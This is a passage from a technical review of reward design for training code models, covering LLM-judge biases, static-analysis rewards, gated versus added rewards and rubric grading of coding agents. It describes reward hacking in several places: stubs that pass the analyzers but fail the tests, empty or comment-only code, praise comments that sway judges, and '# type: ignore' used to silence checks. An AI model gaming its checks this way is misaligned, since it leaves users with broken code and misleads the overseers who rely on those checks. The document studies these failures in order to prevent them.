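| Chat | Atla Selene 70B | 67.4% | 24.4% | 70.0% |

The figures for all pairs seem to count a changed verdict as an error, which would explain how a judge can score so far below 50%. If so, Atla Selene's verdict stayed the same on only about 36% of the chat pairs. A developer who discarded the rest would have better labels but far fewer of them, and probably too many easy pairs.

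The last column comes from only 30 pairs per setting, so each figure could easily be off by about eight points. Other programmers agreed with the user on only about two-thirds of the edits, so a judge that got 56% of them right was closer to the practical limit than it first appears.

### Comments, names and length

A judge can pass the swap test and still respond to the wrong things. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and incorrect solutions to contest problems and changed them in ways that left their behavior the same. They then had several models decide whether each program was correct. These are GPT-4o's results for Python:

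| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| A comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| A comment claiming an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| A comment claiming a beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Long random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |

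A two-word comment raised the share of broken programs that GPT-4o accepted by 12 percentage points. The effect was larger for some other models. The same comment raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama-3.1-70B accepted from 49% to 83%. Claiming that an expert wrote the code made little difference to most models, but claiming that a beginner wrote it usually hurt.

Padding incorrect programs with enough unused code also made a judge more likely to accept them. A single unused function had no consistent effect, but when Moon and colleagues added eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect programs instead of 37%.

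Claims in the prompt can have similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges one correct and one incorrect answer, with a short note about each. One note said that the first answer was a revision "edited for clarity and correctness". On hard program repairs, this note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43% to 62% when the first answer was correct and lowered it from 55% to 37% when the first answer was incorrect. But a note saying that the first answer was long and detailed made the model less likely to choose it. So the usual assumption that judges prefer longer answers doesn't hold for every judge, at least when the prompt only claims that an answer is long.

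All these judges were deciding whether code worked, so the results may not carry over to readability. For example, comments that describe the wrong task make code harder to read, so a readability judge should mark them down.

In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) had nine models score 12 Java classes from 0 to 100, ten times each, before and after several changes to the code's readability. When they replaced variable and method names with the names of vegetables and spices, nearly all the scores fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell by 20% to 78%, depending on the class, while GPT-4o's fell by at most 28%. When they instead removed all the comments, more than half of the average scores didn't change.

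This is encouraging for language-model judges, since vegetable names would confuse any programmer. It also suggests that the emphasis on comments in CodeUltraFeedback came more from the rubric than from any tendency of language models. Simões and Venson asked only for a readability score and didn't mention comments, although they also used newer models than GPT-3.5. No programmers rated the altered classes, so the study shows that the models noticed bad names, but not whether they took off the right number of points.

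Bad names had opposite effects in the two experiments. Long random names made judges more likely to call a program correct, while vegetable names made judges call it less readable. A developer should test for bias with the same prompt that will produce the training labels, because names may strongly affect a judge's readability grades without affecting its correctness verdicts, or the reverse.

Mittal and colleagues compared these tendencies with programmers' choices. They had a model describe how the answers in each pair differed, then estimated how much weight programmers and judges gave to each kind of difference. In chat, judges favored longer explanations, while programmers favored shorter ones. In code completion, judges gave less weight than programmers to clarity and more to whether the code seemed to work. Mittal and colleagues suggested that clarity may depend on information outside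 the snippet that only the programmer has, such as a team's conventions.

### Whether AI feedback clarifies the criteria

If programmers disagree because the instructions are vague, clearer instructions should reduce the disagreement. Researchers tested this in a study presented at a software engineering workshop in April 2026. They collected more than 2,400 ratings of AI-generated code in five programming languages, covering readability, modularity, style, understandability and effort. Some ratings came from people working alone, and others from people who received AI feedback based on a rubric. With the feedback, Cronbach's alpha rose by as much as 0.19. The researchers concluded that the feedback had cleared up ambiguities without suppressing real differences of opinion.

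Cronbach's alpha is a different measure from Krippendorff's. For *k* raters, it is

$$\alpha_C = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{Var}(X_i)}{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}X_i\right)}\right)$$

where *Xᵢ* is the set of scores from rater *i*. It is high when the raters' scores rise and fall together, even if the scores themselves differ. If one rater gives three programs 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, Cronbach's alpha is a perfect 1, although the two never give the same score. The two measures can diverge widely. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95 across its tasks and a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.01 between its raters.

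The rise of 0.19 could mean that the raters now understood the criteria in the same way, or that they adjusted their scores toward the AI's suggestions. Either would make their scores rise and fall together. The correlation between readability and understandability, which reached 0.85, is just as ambiguous. The raters might have grasped how the two are related, or they might have stopped distinguishing them.

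Two extra groups would help separate these explanations. One would receive the rubric without AI feedback, and the other would receive AI feedback with deliberate mistakes, such as praise for a program with confusing names. If the second group repeated the mistakes, its members were following the AI. Until someone runs a test like this, using such ratings to validate a similar AI judge would be risky, because the judge's scores might match the ratings only because the raters followed the AI's feedback.

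### Can one label stand for readability?

*PrismaCoder* (2026) supports the case that a precise rubric solves most of the problem of getting language-model judges to agree with people. In the study, 20 people and three language-model judges scored 100 samples of Python and HTML, half the time with a single overall score and half the time with a rubric. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge and the people was 0.30 to 0.51 with overall scores and 0.86 to 0.92 with the rubric, which is high enough for almost any purpose. The scores covered more than readability, which probably helped, but the gain is still very large.

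A rubric also makes a judge's mistakes easier to find, because two people can discuss a question like "Do the names describe what the variables hold?" with the code in front of them. Some readability problems are obvious without a survey, such as naming a variable `parsley` when it holds a tax rate.

Those who doubt that one label is enough can reply that the agreement in *PrismaCoder* was only about the rubric's questions. The people and the judges were answering the same narrower questions, so they had less to disagree about. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* studied something closer to the original question. Its programmers rated related aspects of the code before giving their own verdict on its readability, and they still didn't agree consistently. Rating the parts first apparently didn't lead them to weigh those parts in the same way.

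Preferences also depend on the project. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers, who generally said that company or project requirements influenced all four properties in the study. A comment on every step might suit a tutorial but annoy the maintainers of a mature library.

Averaging such preferences can serve the minority badly. Suppose 60% of programmers prefer the commented version of a function and 40% prefer the plain one. A Bradley-Terry reward model would score the commented version only about 0.4 higher. But GRPO rescales even small gaps, so a policy trained for long enough would write the commented version almost every time, including for the 40% who don't want it. This would happen even though the labels were accurate.

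The experts agreed on commenting only about as often as chance would predict, which supports the doubters on that point. A developer would do better to leave the amount of commenting to the user's instructions than to include it in a general reward. People agree weakly but measurably on readability as a whole, which supports a narrower reward for features that most programmers accept, such as descriptive names. Its training data would leave out preference pairs that programmers disagree on. A team with its own written conventions has an easier task, because its rubric only has to measure whether code follows them.

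It is less clear how much of the remaining disagreement is stable taste. Programmers may also differ because they were tired or careless, or because the two programs were almost equally good. In that case, averaging is right because it removes only noise. Simões and Venson describe an attempt by Vitale and colleagues to predict individual programmers' ratings with language models. The models did worse than the classifier by Scalabrino and colleagues, which ignores individual differences. That might mean that personal tastes are mostly noise, or that the models had too little information about each person to learn them. Having the same programmers rate the same pairs again a month later would help settle this. If they repeated their own choices while still disagreeing with each other, a single label would discard real preferences.

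## Combining a code-quality score with test results

A developer can combine a code-quality score, whether it comes from people, a judge or a program, with test results by adding the two or by gating one on the other. An added reward is the sum of the credit for passing tests and the credit for quality, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A gated reward gives credit for quality only if the answer passes its tests, as with the 0.4 bonus in the rainfall example. Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums are common and gating is rare, but they advise against sums that let a quality score offset failed tests.

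### How an added reward can favor broken code

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) added a quality score to the reward, using static analysis instead of a judge to produce the score. Their library runs existing tools, such as Pylint for style and MyPy for types, along with checks they wrote themselves. It checks for problems with maintainability, security, performance and reliability, including unused imports, missing docstrings and passwords written into the code.

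Each finding has a severity weight *w*: 0.5 for information only, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If a program has *Nₛ* findings at severity *s*, its quality score is

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}, \qquad W=\sum_s w_s N_s$$

and the full reward is

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

The format score checks that the answer contains one properly marked block of code, and the correctness score is the share of tests passed. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

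The quality score falls steeply at first. A single low-severity finding halves it and lowers the reward by 0.25, nearly as much as the 0.30 lost by failing every test. A tenth such finding lowers the reward by less than 0.005. The score also doesn't adjust for length, which favors short programs because they have fewer places for a finding.

Consider this answer to the rainfall task:

```python
"""Tools for rainfall records."""

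def longest_dry_spell(rainfall_mm: list[float]) -> int:
    """Return the length of the longest run of days without rain."""
    return len(rainfall_mm) + 1
```

It fails every test, because a dry spell can't last longer than the record. But it has docstrings, type annotations and descriptive names, so an analyzer has little or nothing to report. If there are no findings, it scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. A program that passes every test but has one medium and two low findings has a *W* of 4.5 and scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/5.5, or about 0.59. With these weights, a program that fails every test but has no findings scores higher than any working program with a *W* above 1.5, and one medium finding is enough to exceed that threshold.

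A gate would multiply the quality term by 1 if all the tests pass and by 0 otherwise. The table shows both rewards for a group of four well-formatted answers, with the advantages that GRPO would compute from them:

| Answer | Tests passed | *W* | Added reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless but wrong | None | 0 | 0.70 | +0.59 | 0.20 | −1.28 |
| Working, three findings | All | 4.5 | 0.59 | −1.03 | 0.59 | +0.56 |
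| Working, one low finding | All | 1 | 0.75 | +1.34 | 0.75 | +1.31 |
| Half working, one low finding | Half | 1 | 0.60 | −0.90 | 0.35 | −0.58 |

The added reward makes the useless function more likely and one of the working programs less likely. The gated reward reverses this. Every well-formatted program that passes earns at least 0.5, and every program that fails a test earns less.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of the two methods. It rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for the quality of its written reasoning. When the reasoning score was simply added to the test reward, the score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps while the model's coding performance stalled. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed worked better, and a strict gate worked best. These results may not carry over fully to code quality, because a model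 can polish its reasoning without changing the program, while most ways of tidying a program involve editing it.

### What gating costs

Gating gives little information about quality when few answers pass. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of passing and the policy samples eight answers per task. In 43% of groups no answer passes, and in another 38% only one does. If all the failing answers earn the same reward, quality can affect training only when at least two answers pass, which happens in 19% of groups. At a 50% pass rate, at least two answers pass in 96% of groups.

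If the test reward is also all-or-nothing, the model learns nothing from groups with no passing answer. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) argues for partial credit for this reason in its work on secure code. *RLPF* (2026) reports a similar problem with rewards for fast code. Without partial credit for failing programs, the model still learned, but its later progress was less stable. A reasonable compromise is to give, from the start, partial credit for each test passed, but to give credit for quality only when all the tests pass.

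An added reward does provide a quality signal on hard tasks, but that signal may be harmful. If all eight answers fail every test, their rewards differ only by quality score, and GRPO magnifies even small differences. The policy then learns to write tidier code that doesn't work. Some of those habits might help once the policy can solve the task, but it might also learn to write stubs like the one above.

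### Three small models trained with the added reward

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 200 synthetic Python problems because they judged standard benchmarks too simple to reveal many differences in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the problems, each with tests and a flawed starter program to improve. One starter program only needed to add up task priorities, but it also opened a log file and hashed every category name.

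| Model | Quality without → with quality reward | Correctness without → with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The baselines appear to be models trained without the quality reward, although the paper labels them only with the models' names, which could also mean the untrained models. The paper's text compares training with and without the quality reward, and the baseline totals are further evidence. OLMo's baseline total is 0.410, but its quality and correctness scores alone would contribute 0.487 under the full formula. All three totals fit a formula that drops the quality term and doubles the other weights, to 0.4 for format and 0.6 for correctness. If so, the table separates the effect of the quality reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.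 But the paper's gains in total reward, such as Qwen's rise from 0.603 to 0.785, mean little because they compare totals from two different formulas.

Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness holds for Qwen and Llama but not for OLMo, whose correctness fell by more than a quarter. Under their formula, OLMo's better quality added 0.037 to the reward and its failed tests subtracted only 0.026, so the two changes together raised the reward. The paper gives no margins of error, so the drop could be partly chance, but adding the two scores does allow a gain in quality to outweigh a loss of correctness.

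As a check for reward hacking, annotators compared pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen, shown in random order, without knowing which version wrote which. They preferred the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is better evidence than the analyzer's scores, because the annotators' opinions were not used in the reward.

It is less clear what the annotators were responding to. The paper calls them experts but doesn't give their number, their backgrounds or how the researchers recruited them. Their only instruction was to click on the snippet they thought was "of higher quality", which covers more than readability. The quality-trained Qwen also passed more tests and wrote shorter code, so the annotators may have preferred its code for either reason. There was no annotator comparison for OLMo, the model whose code became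 less correct.

The printed examples are also mixed. In one, the quality-trained Qwen leaves out an unused import, adds type annotations and replaces a clumsy loop with a call to `sum`. In another, it computes a hash and never uses it. A third has an unused import and is supposed to return an integer, but sometimes returns the word "Overflow" instead. Since the starter programs contained deliberate flaws, Qwen may mainly have learned to remove existing clutter, which is useful but different from writing clear code from scratch.

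### REAL, an all-or-nothing check

REAL is another training method that adds a static-analysis score to test results. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Its reward is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

The function score is the share of tests passed. The quality score is 1 if the analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Code that can't run earns −1 overall. The paper doesn't give the weight *α*, but it describes the two scores as "averaged", which suggests 0.5. In that case, a program that runs with no findings but fails every test earns the same as one that passes every test but has one finding.

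For maintainability, the analyzer is MyPy, which reports missing type annotations and values of the wrong type. Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 programming problems and tested them on another 519. They used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, and also trained each model on the test score alone and the quality score alone. These are the results for the largest and smallest models:

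| Model and reward | Pass the tests | No MyPy findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B, tests and quality | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B, quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
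| 0.5B, tests and quality | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |

Training on tests alone did not improve the MyPy results. Training on quality alone made the small model's MyPy results almost perfect, but only 4.4% of its programs worked. In an earlier security experiment, a quality-only reward led a model to write empty code or only comments, which contain no defects.

With the added reward, the 7B model was no less correct than when trained on tests alone. One likely reason is that the MyPy check is easy to pass. Once nearly every answer passes, those answers all get the same quality credit and differ only in their test results. Yao and colleagues did see the quality reward level off before the test reward in an example from their database-security tasks. But adding a quality reward can still reduce correctness. On one of their security datasets, the smallest model passed the tests on 58.5% of tasks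 with the combined reward and 73.2% with tests alone.

Much of the rise from 15.8% to 92.3% could come from the model learning to add type annotations. MyPy reports missing annotations, and the paper doesn't break the results down by type of finding. Annotations help readers by showing what a function expects, but they don't improve its names or structure. MyPy also supplied both the reward and the final maintainability score, much as GPT-3.5 did for CodeUltraFeedback, and no programmers assessed the code.

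### A gated reward on larger models

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested a gated reward on two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B. GRPO rewarded answers that passed their tests with no analyzer findings. To compare the trained models with the originals, Kadam had each model write four answers per task. A program then chose the answer with the fewest weighted findings from those that passed the example tests.

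| Measure | 31B, original → trained | 26B, original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 8.9 → 8.4 | 9.9 → 9.4 |
| Judge's score out of 5 | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |

Training reduced the number of issues by about a third. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard branches and loops are to follow, changed by less than the margin of error for both models, and the judge's score rose clearly only for the smaller model. Human ratings of the trained models were 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Kadam also trained the models with DPO on pairs in which both programs passed the tests and the chosen one had fewer findings. Those pairs avoid the pass-or-fail problem in Sivapiran and Uddin's data, but human ratings rose by only 0.02 points.

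These results are surprising because the number of issues had seemed to be a good guide to quality. When Kadam rated 440 outputs without knowing which model or technique had produced them, the ratings correlated at −0.81 with the number of issues. But those outputs came from four models of different strength, so the count may separate a strong model's code from a weak model's without showing whether one model's code has improved. It may also have stopped tracking quality once training targeted it.

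The annotators in Robeyns and Aitchison's study saw a much larger difference, probably because the study's baseline was weaker. Its model had only 3 billion parameters and worked from deliberately flawed programs, while Kadam's original models were stronger and already used an analyzer to choose their best answer. It makes sense for a developer to try choosing answers this way first, since it removes many of the analyzer's findings without any training.

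The gate's effect on correctness was also unclear. On HumanEval+, the 31B model's pass rate fell from 94.0% to 88.3%, while the 26B model's rose from 86.4% to 92.9%. On programming contests held after both models' training cutoffs, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error.

### Static analysis or a judge

Static analysis usually takes less time and computation than a language-model judge. Robeyns and Aitchison's library takes less than a second per answer on ordinary processors, while Fan and colleagues considered strong language-model judges too slow and expensive for the many samples that reinforcement learning requires. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that using static analysis instead of tests cut training time by up to half for some models. The static-analysis reward also improved correctness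 more consistently than a test reward in three of the four models studied.

An analyzer is also more repeatable, since the same version with the same settings will normally report the same findings every time, whereas many judges in the previous section changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. But an analyzer can be consistently wrong about readability. REAL's MyPy check would reject the clear rainfall loop because it has no type annotations, but would accept the cryptic one-liner if its first line became `def longest_dry_spell(r: list[float]) -> int:`.

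Robeyns and Aitchison's library runs more checks, but adding a docstring would fix one of the problems it is likely to report. A complexity check wouldn't help much, since both versions contain one loop and one condition. A good judge could flag the one-liner as harder to follow, or `parsley` as a bad name for a tax rate. But a judge could also miss an unused variable in a long file that an analyzer would find immediately.

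A policy can also game judges and static analyzers in different ways. Comments that praise the code can raise a judge's score. They don't affect an analyzer's score, but if the analyzer counts missing docstrings, a policy can satisfy it by writing "Get the total" under a function called `get_total`. So static analysis can encourage needless commenting, just as the CodeUltraFeedback rubric did. The policy could also delete useful code that triggers a finding, or add a comment that turns the check off, such as `# type: ignore` for MyPy. Trainers can prevent the last of these by removing such comments before running the analyzer.

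Some projects combine static analysis with model judges, as *BoT-GRPO* (2026) does to reward code for web interfaces. This makes sense if the analyzer checks for unused code and wrong types and the judge evaluates names and structure. Requiring code to pass the tests before it receives either score would avoid rewarding broken code. But if the two scores are added together, a high score on one can still offset a low score on the other, so a clean analyzer report could make up for bad names.

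## Rubric grading in the training of repository-level coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a repository, meaning all the files of a software project. It searches the code, edits files and runs commands, often over dozens of steps, and finishes with a patch, the set of changes to the code. Researchers have written rubrics to grade these patches and the steps that lead to them, but the best-documented rubrics mainly help agents pass more tests. Two companies, Cursor and Cosine, say they also rewarded cleaner code, but neither has published results that separate the effect of that reward from the rest of the training.

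### What a grader needs to know about a repository

Suppose an agent has to add the dry-spell function to a weather project. The clear loop from earlier would do well if a judge saw nothing else. But suppose the project already has a helper function, `longest_run`, that finds the longest stretch of a list meeting any condition. A maintainer would probably prefer this version:

```python
def longest_dry_spell(rainfall_mm):
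    """Return the length of the longest run of days without rain."""
    return longest_run(rainfall_mm, lambda amount: amount == 0)
```

The loop is still easy to read, but adding it would leave the project with two pieces of code that do the same job. A grader can penalize this duplication only if it has information about the existing helper. It also needs information about local conventions, such as putting the unit in a variable's name, to penalize code that breaks them. Mittal and colleagues suspected that judges gave clarity less weight than programmers did partly because the judges lacked this kind of information.

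No fixed rubric can list the helpers and conventions of every project, so some researchers have a model write a new rubric for each task. Researchers also have to decide whether to grade the final patch or the whole run, including every search and command. The patch and the run can differ a lot in quality. For example, an agent might open the same file ten times and then write a clear patch.

### How Agentic Rubrics works

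Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, describe a method for writing such rubrics, developed at the data company Scale AI. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives a description of a problem and a copy of the repository. It reads the relevant code without attempting a fix, then writes a checklist with four parts, which the researchers call axes:

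| Axis | Number of criteria | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|---|
| File Change | 4 to 8 | Whether the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient |
| Spec Alignment | 3 to 6 | Whether the patch does what the problem description requires |
| Integrity | 3 to 6 | Whether the patch avoids weakening tests, mass renaming and needless new dependencies |
| Runtime | 3 to 6 | Whether the code should behave correctly when it runs |

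Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ* of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). A judge, GPT-5, then reads the problem, the patch and the rubric, and gives each criterion a mark *sᵢ* of 1 or 0. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The judge can't look anything up in the repository, so each criterion has to contain the details needed to check it. When Claude wrote rubrics from the problem description alone, the criteria were vague, such as one that required a change to whichever file generated a certain kind of HTML. When Claude had access to the repository, it named the class and the file.

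This design could work well for readability. The agent's instructions include learning the project's coding style, so one criterion could be "Puts the unit in the name of any new rainfall variable, as in `rainfall_mm`". But none of the four axes covers names or clarity, and Raghavendra and colleagues later classed purely stylistic criteria as less useful.

The rubrics do cover some aspects of maintainability, such as unrelated edits and leftover debugging code. However, their preference for small patches can conflict with readability. Suppose the weather project contains the cryptic one-liner, and a user asks for days with less than 1 mm of rain to count as dry. One agent changes `if a` to `if a >= 1` and leaves the rest alone. Another makes the same correction but also replaces the one-liner with the clear loop. A short rubric in the style of Agentic Rubrics might grade them like this:

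| Criterion | Weight | Small edit | Clear rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the condition for a dry day | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts days with less than 1 mm as dry | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the existing tests unchanged | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Still returns 0 for an empty list | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.78** |

Many maintainers would agree with this ranking, because small patches are easier to review and tidying can go in a separate commit. But an agent trained on such scores would learn to leave cryptic code unchanged.

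### How well the rubrics pick working patches

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Two models each wrote 16 patches per problem. The researchers then compared several ways of picking one of the 16, and checked how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
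|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A judge's direct estimate, without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics achieved more than half of the possible improvement over a random choice. Their lead over a judge without a rubric is less certain because each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, though rubrics scored higher for both models. Removing access to the repository lowered the rubric score by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches, to slightly below that of the judge without a rubric, but by only 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's patches.

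The method also costs less than using tests written by an agent. A rubric cost about 25 cents to write and each patch 0.3 cents to grade, so choosing from 16 patches cost 29 cents, compared with 52 cents for the tests. The low grading cost would suit GRPO, which needs grades for many answers to the same task. But Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose among finished patches. They left training a coding model on the scores to future work and listed reward hacking among the problems it would raise.

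The rubrics sometimes caught problems that the tests missed. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure with a small inset chart. A patch by Qwen3-32B stopped the crash by giving the inset a size of zero when the library couldn't measure it. The patch passed the tests, but the library ignored the inset when working out the figure's layout. The patch failed the rubric criteria requiring the inset to keep its proper size and position.

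To see how common such cases were, the researchers had GPT-5 review failed rubric criteria from patches that passed their tests but scored below 0.7 overall. It classed 54% of the failures as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. The other 46% included criteria that required one particular fix when others would have worked. These figures are rough because GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly checking its own work.

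### What predicting the tests leaves out

A rubric that predicts test results well doesn't necessarily measure anything the tests don't. The best evidence on this comes from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* by Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), who adapted the method and scored 7,291 patches that 15 systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch would score higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance.

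| Criteria used for the score | Average probability |
|---|---|
| All four axes | 0.826 |
| File Change only | 0.773 |
| Spec Alignment only | 0.766 |
| Runtime only | 0.760 |
| Integrity only | 0.583 |

Integrity, which includes some of the criteria closest to maintainability, hardly predicted test results. Gerek and colleagues point out that a patch can avoid needless changes without fixing the problem. One would expect this weak relationship if Integrity measures something tests don't, but it doesn't prove that Integrity measures quality well.

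The work by Gerek and colleagues shows a risk in using test results to refine a rubric. They improved their rubric-writing prompt with an automated search that used test verdicts as feedback, which suited their purpose of estimating how far a patch meets a task's requirements. But such a search favors a criterion about clear names only if code with clear names also passes more tests. A developer who wanted a readability rubric would have to refine it against programmers' judgments instead.

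The choice of criteria also affects the scores more than the judge's inconsistency does. When the judge graded a patch repeatedly with the same rubric, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.02. When Gerek and colleagues had the agent write a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average, and the ranking of patches often changed too. In training, all the answers in a GRPO group should therefore get the same rubric. Even then, the criteria the agent happened to write would partly determine which answers training reinforces. Averaging the scores from several rubrics would reduce this problem, but each extra rubric would cost about 25 cents.

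The rubrics also gave low scores to some good patches. Of the 500 patches written by the projects' own developers, 47 scored below 0.5. Some of those may have had real shortcomings, but others probably solved the problem in a way the rubric didn't allow for.

### Rubrics that train an agent to search better

Other researchers have trained agents with rubrics, but to improve how the agents work rather than how readable their code is. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric to build better training examples for Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. In one version of the method, the agent proposed up to five possible actions at each step, such as opening a file or running a test. A second ByteDance model graded each action from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria:

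- following a set workflow, which included reproducing the problem and running tests
- gaining useful information
- planning from what the agent had already found
- avoiding errors and loops

The agent carried out only the highest-scoring action. The researchers kept each run whose final patch passed its tests and later fine-tuned the model on 500 such runs.

None of the criteria concerns the patch's readability. Huang and colleagues also report that the grader was encouraged to favor actions that advanced the fix over cosmetic ones, so an agent might have lost marks for renaming a confusing variable.

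Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, used a rubric as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model writes criteria for each problem, covering where the fault is, what kind of edit should fix it, whether the agent avoids pointless repetition and how many steps it should need. A reward model then gives the finished run a rubric score *s* between 0 and 1. The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the patch fails its tests} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if it passes} \end{cases} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \gamma < 1$$

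If *γ* is 0.7, for example, failing runs earn between 0 and 0.3 and passing runs earn between 0.7 and 1. A good rubric score therefore cannot raise a failing run above a passing one, which was possible with the simple sums in the previous section.

This protection works only when a group contains both passing and failing runs. If every run fails, the policy learns only from the rubric scores for that group. This helps SWE-TRACE because a failing agent can still learn to look in the right file, but a gated reward would be safer for a readability score.

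Both studies compared their method with training on test results alone. The table gives their results on SWE-bench Verified. The Seed-OSS-36B results are for the version of the method with five possible actions at each step.

| Model and training signal | Problems solved | Average effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B, tests only | 36.6% | 35.2 turns |
| Seed-OSS-36B, tests and rubric | 42.6% | 32.0 turns |
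| Qwen3-4B, tests only | 36.2% | 29,800 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, tests and rubric | 38.9% | 26,800 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B, tests only | 61.1% | 30,600 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B, tests and rubric | 63.5% | 27,600 tokens |

The agents solved more problems with less effort in every comparison. The SWE-TRACE gains are only slightly larger than the standard error of a single score on 500 tasks, but both models improved, which is encouraging. The gain for Seed-OSS-36B is larger, though the rubric may not account for all of it, because the grader also saw the correct patch while choosing actions and could steer the agent towards the right file. Testing a grader with the correct patch but no rubric would show how much this contributed.

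Both studies measured more than the pass rate. Huang and colleagues found that avoidable errors, such as trying to open a file that doesn't exist, fell from 32.7% of runs to 27.8%, and that agents ran tests more often. Han and colleagues measured token use and, for a related method of choosing actions after training, waiting time. These outcomes matter to users, but they don't show whether a programmer would find the patches easier to read. Han and colleagues argue that test rewards can't encode a preference for better patches, but they measured patch quality only by whether the patches passed.

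A reward model can also score an agent's work without a written rubric. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that using such a model in reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by three percentage points, which is another gain in passing tests.

### Cursor's rewards for style and brevity

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, is more explicit about rewarding the code itself. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that the company built by training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The training reward depended on "the code's correctness, succinctness, and conformance to software engineering principles". Cursor also added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished.

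Cursor describes these rewards only in general terms. It doesn't give their weights, define good style, or say whether a program or a language model did the grading. The definition matters because rewarding succinctness by counting lines would have favored the cryptic rainfall function over the clear loop. Rewarding patches for leaving out unnecessary changes could have had quite a different effect.

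According to the report, Cursor used a method similar to GRPO but didn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so that trivial differences between equally correct answers would count less than large ones. If two clear answers get a bonus and two cryptic ones get none, the division produces advantages of +1 and −1 whether the bonus is 0.004 or 0.4. Without it, the advantages are +0.002 and −0.002 for the smaller bonus, and +0.2 and −0.2 for the larger. Cursor also removed GRPO's adjustment for answer length, which can work against longer but clearer code.

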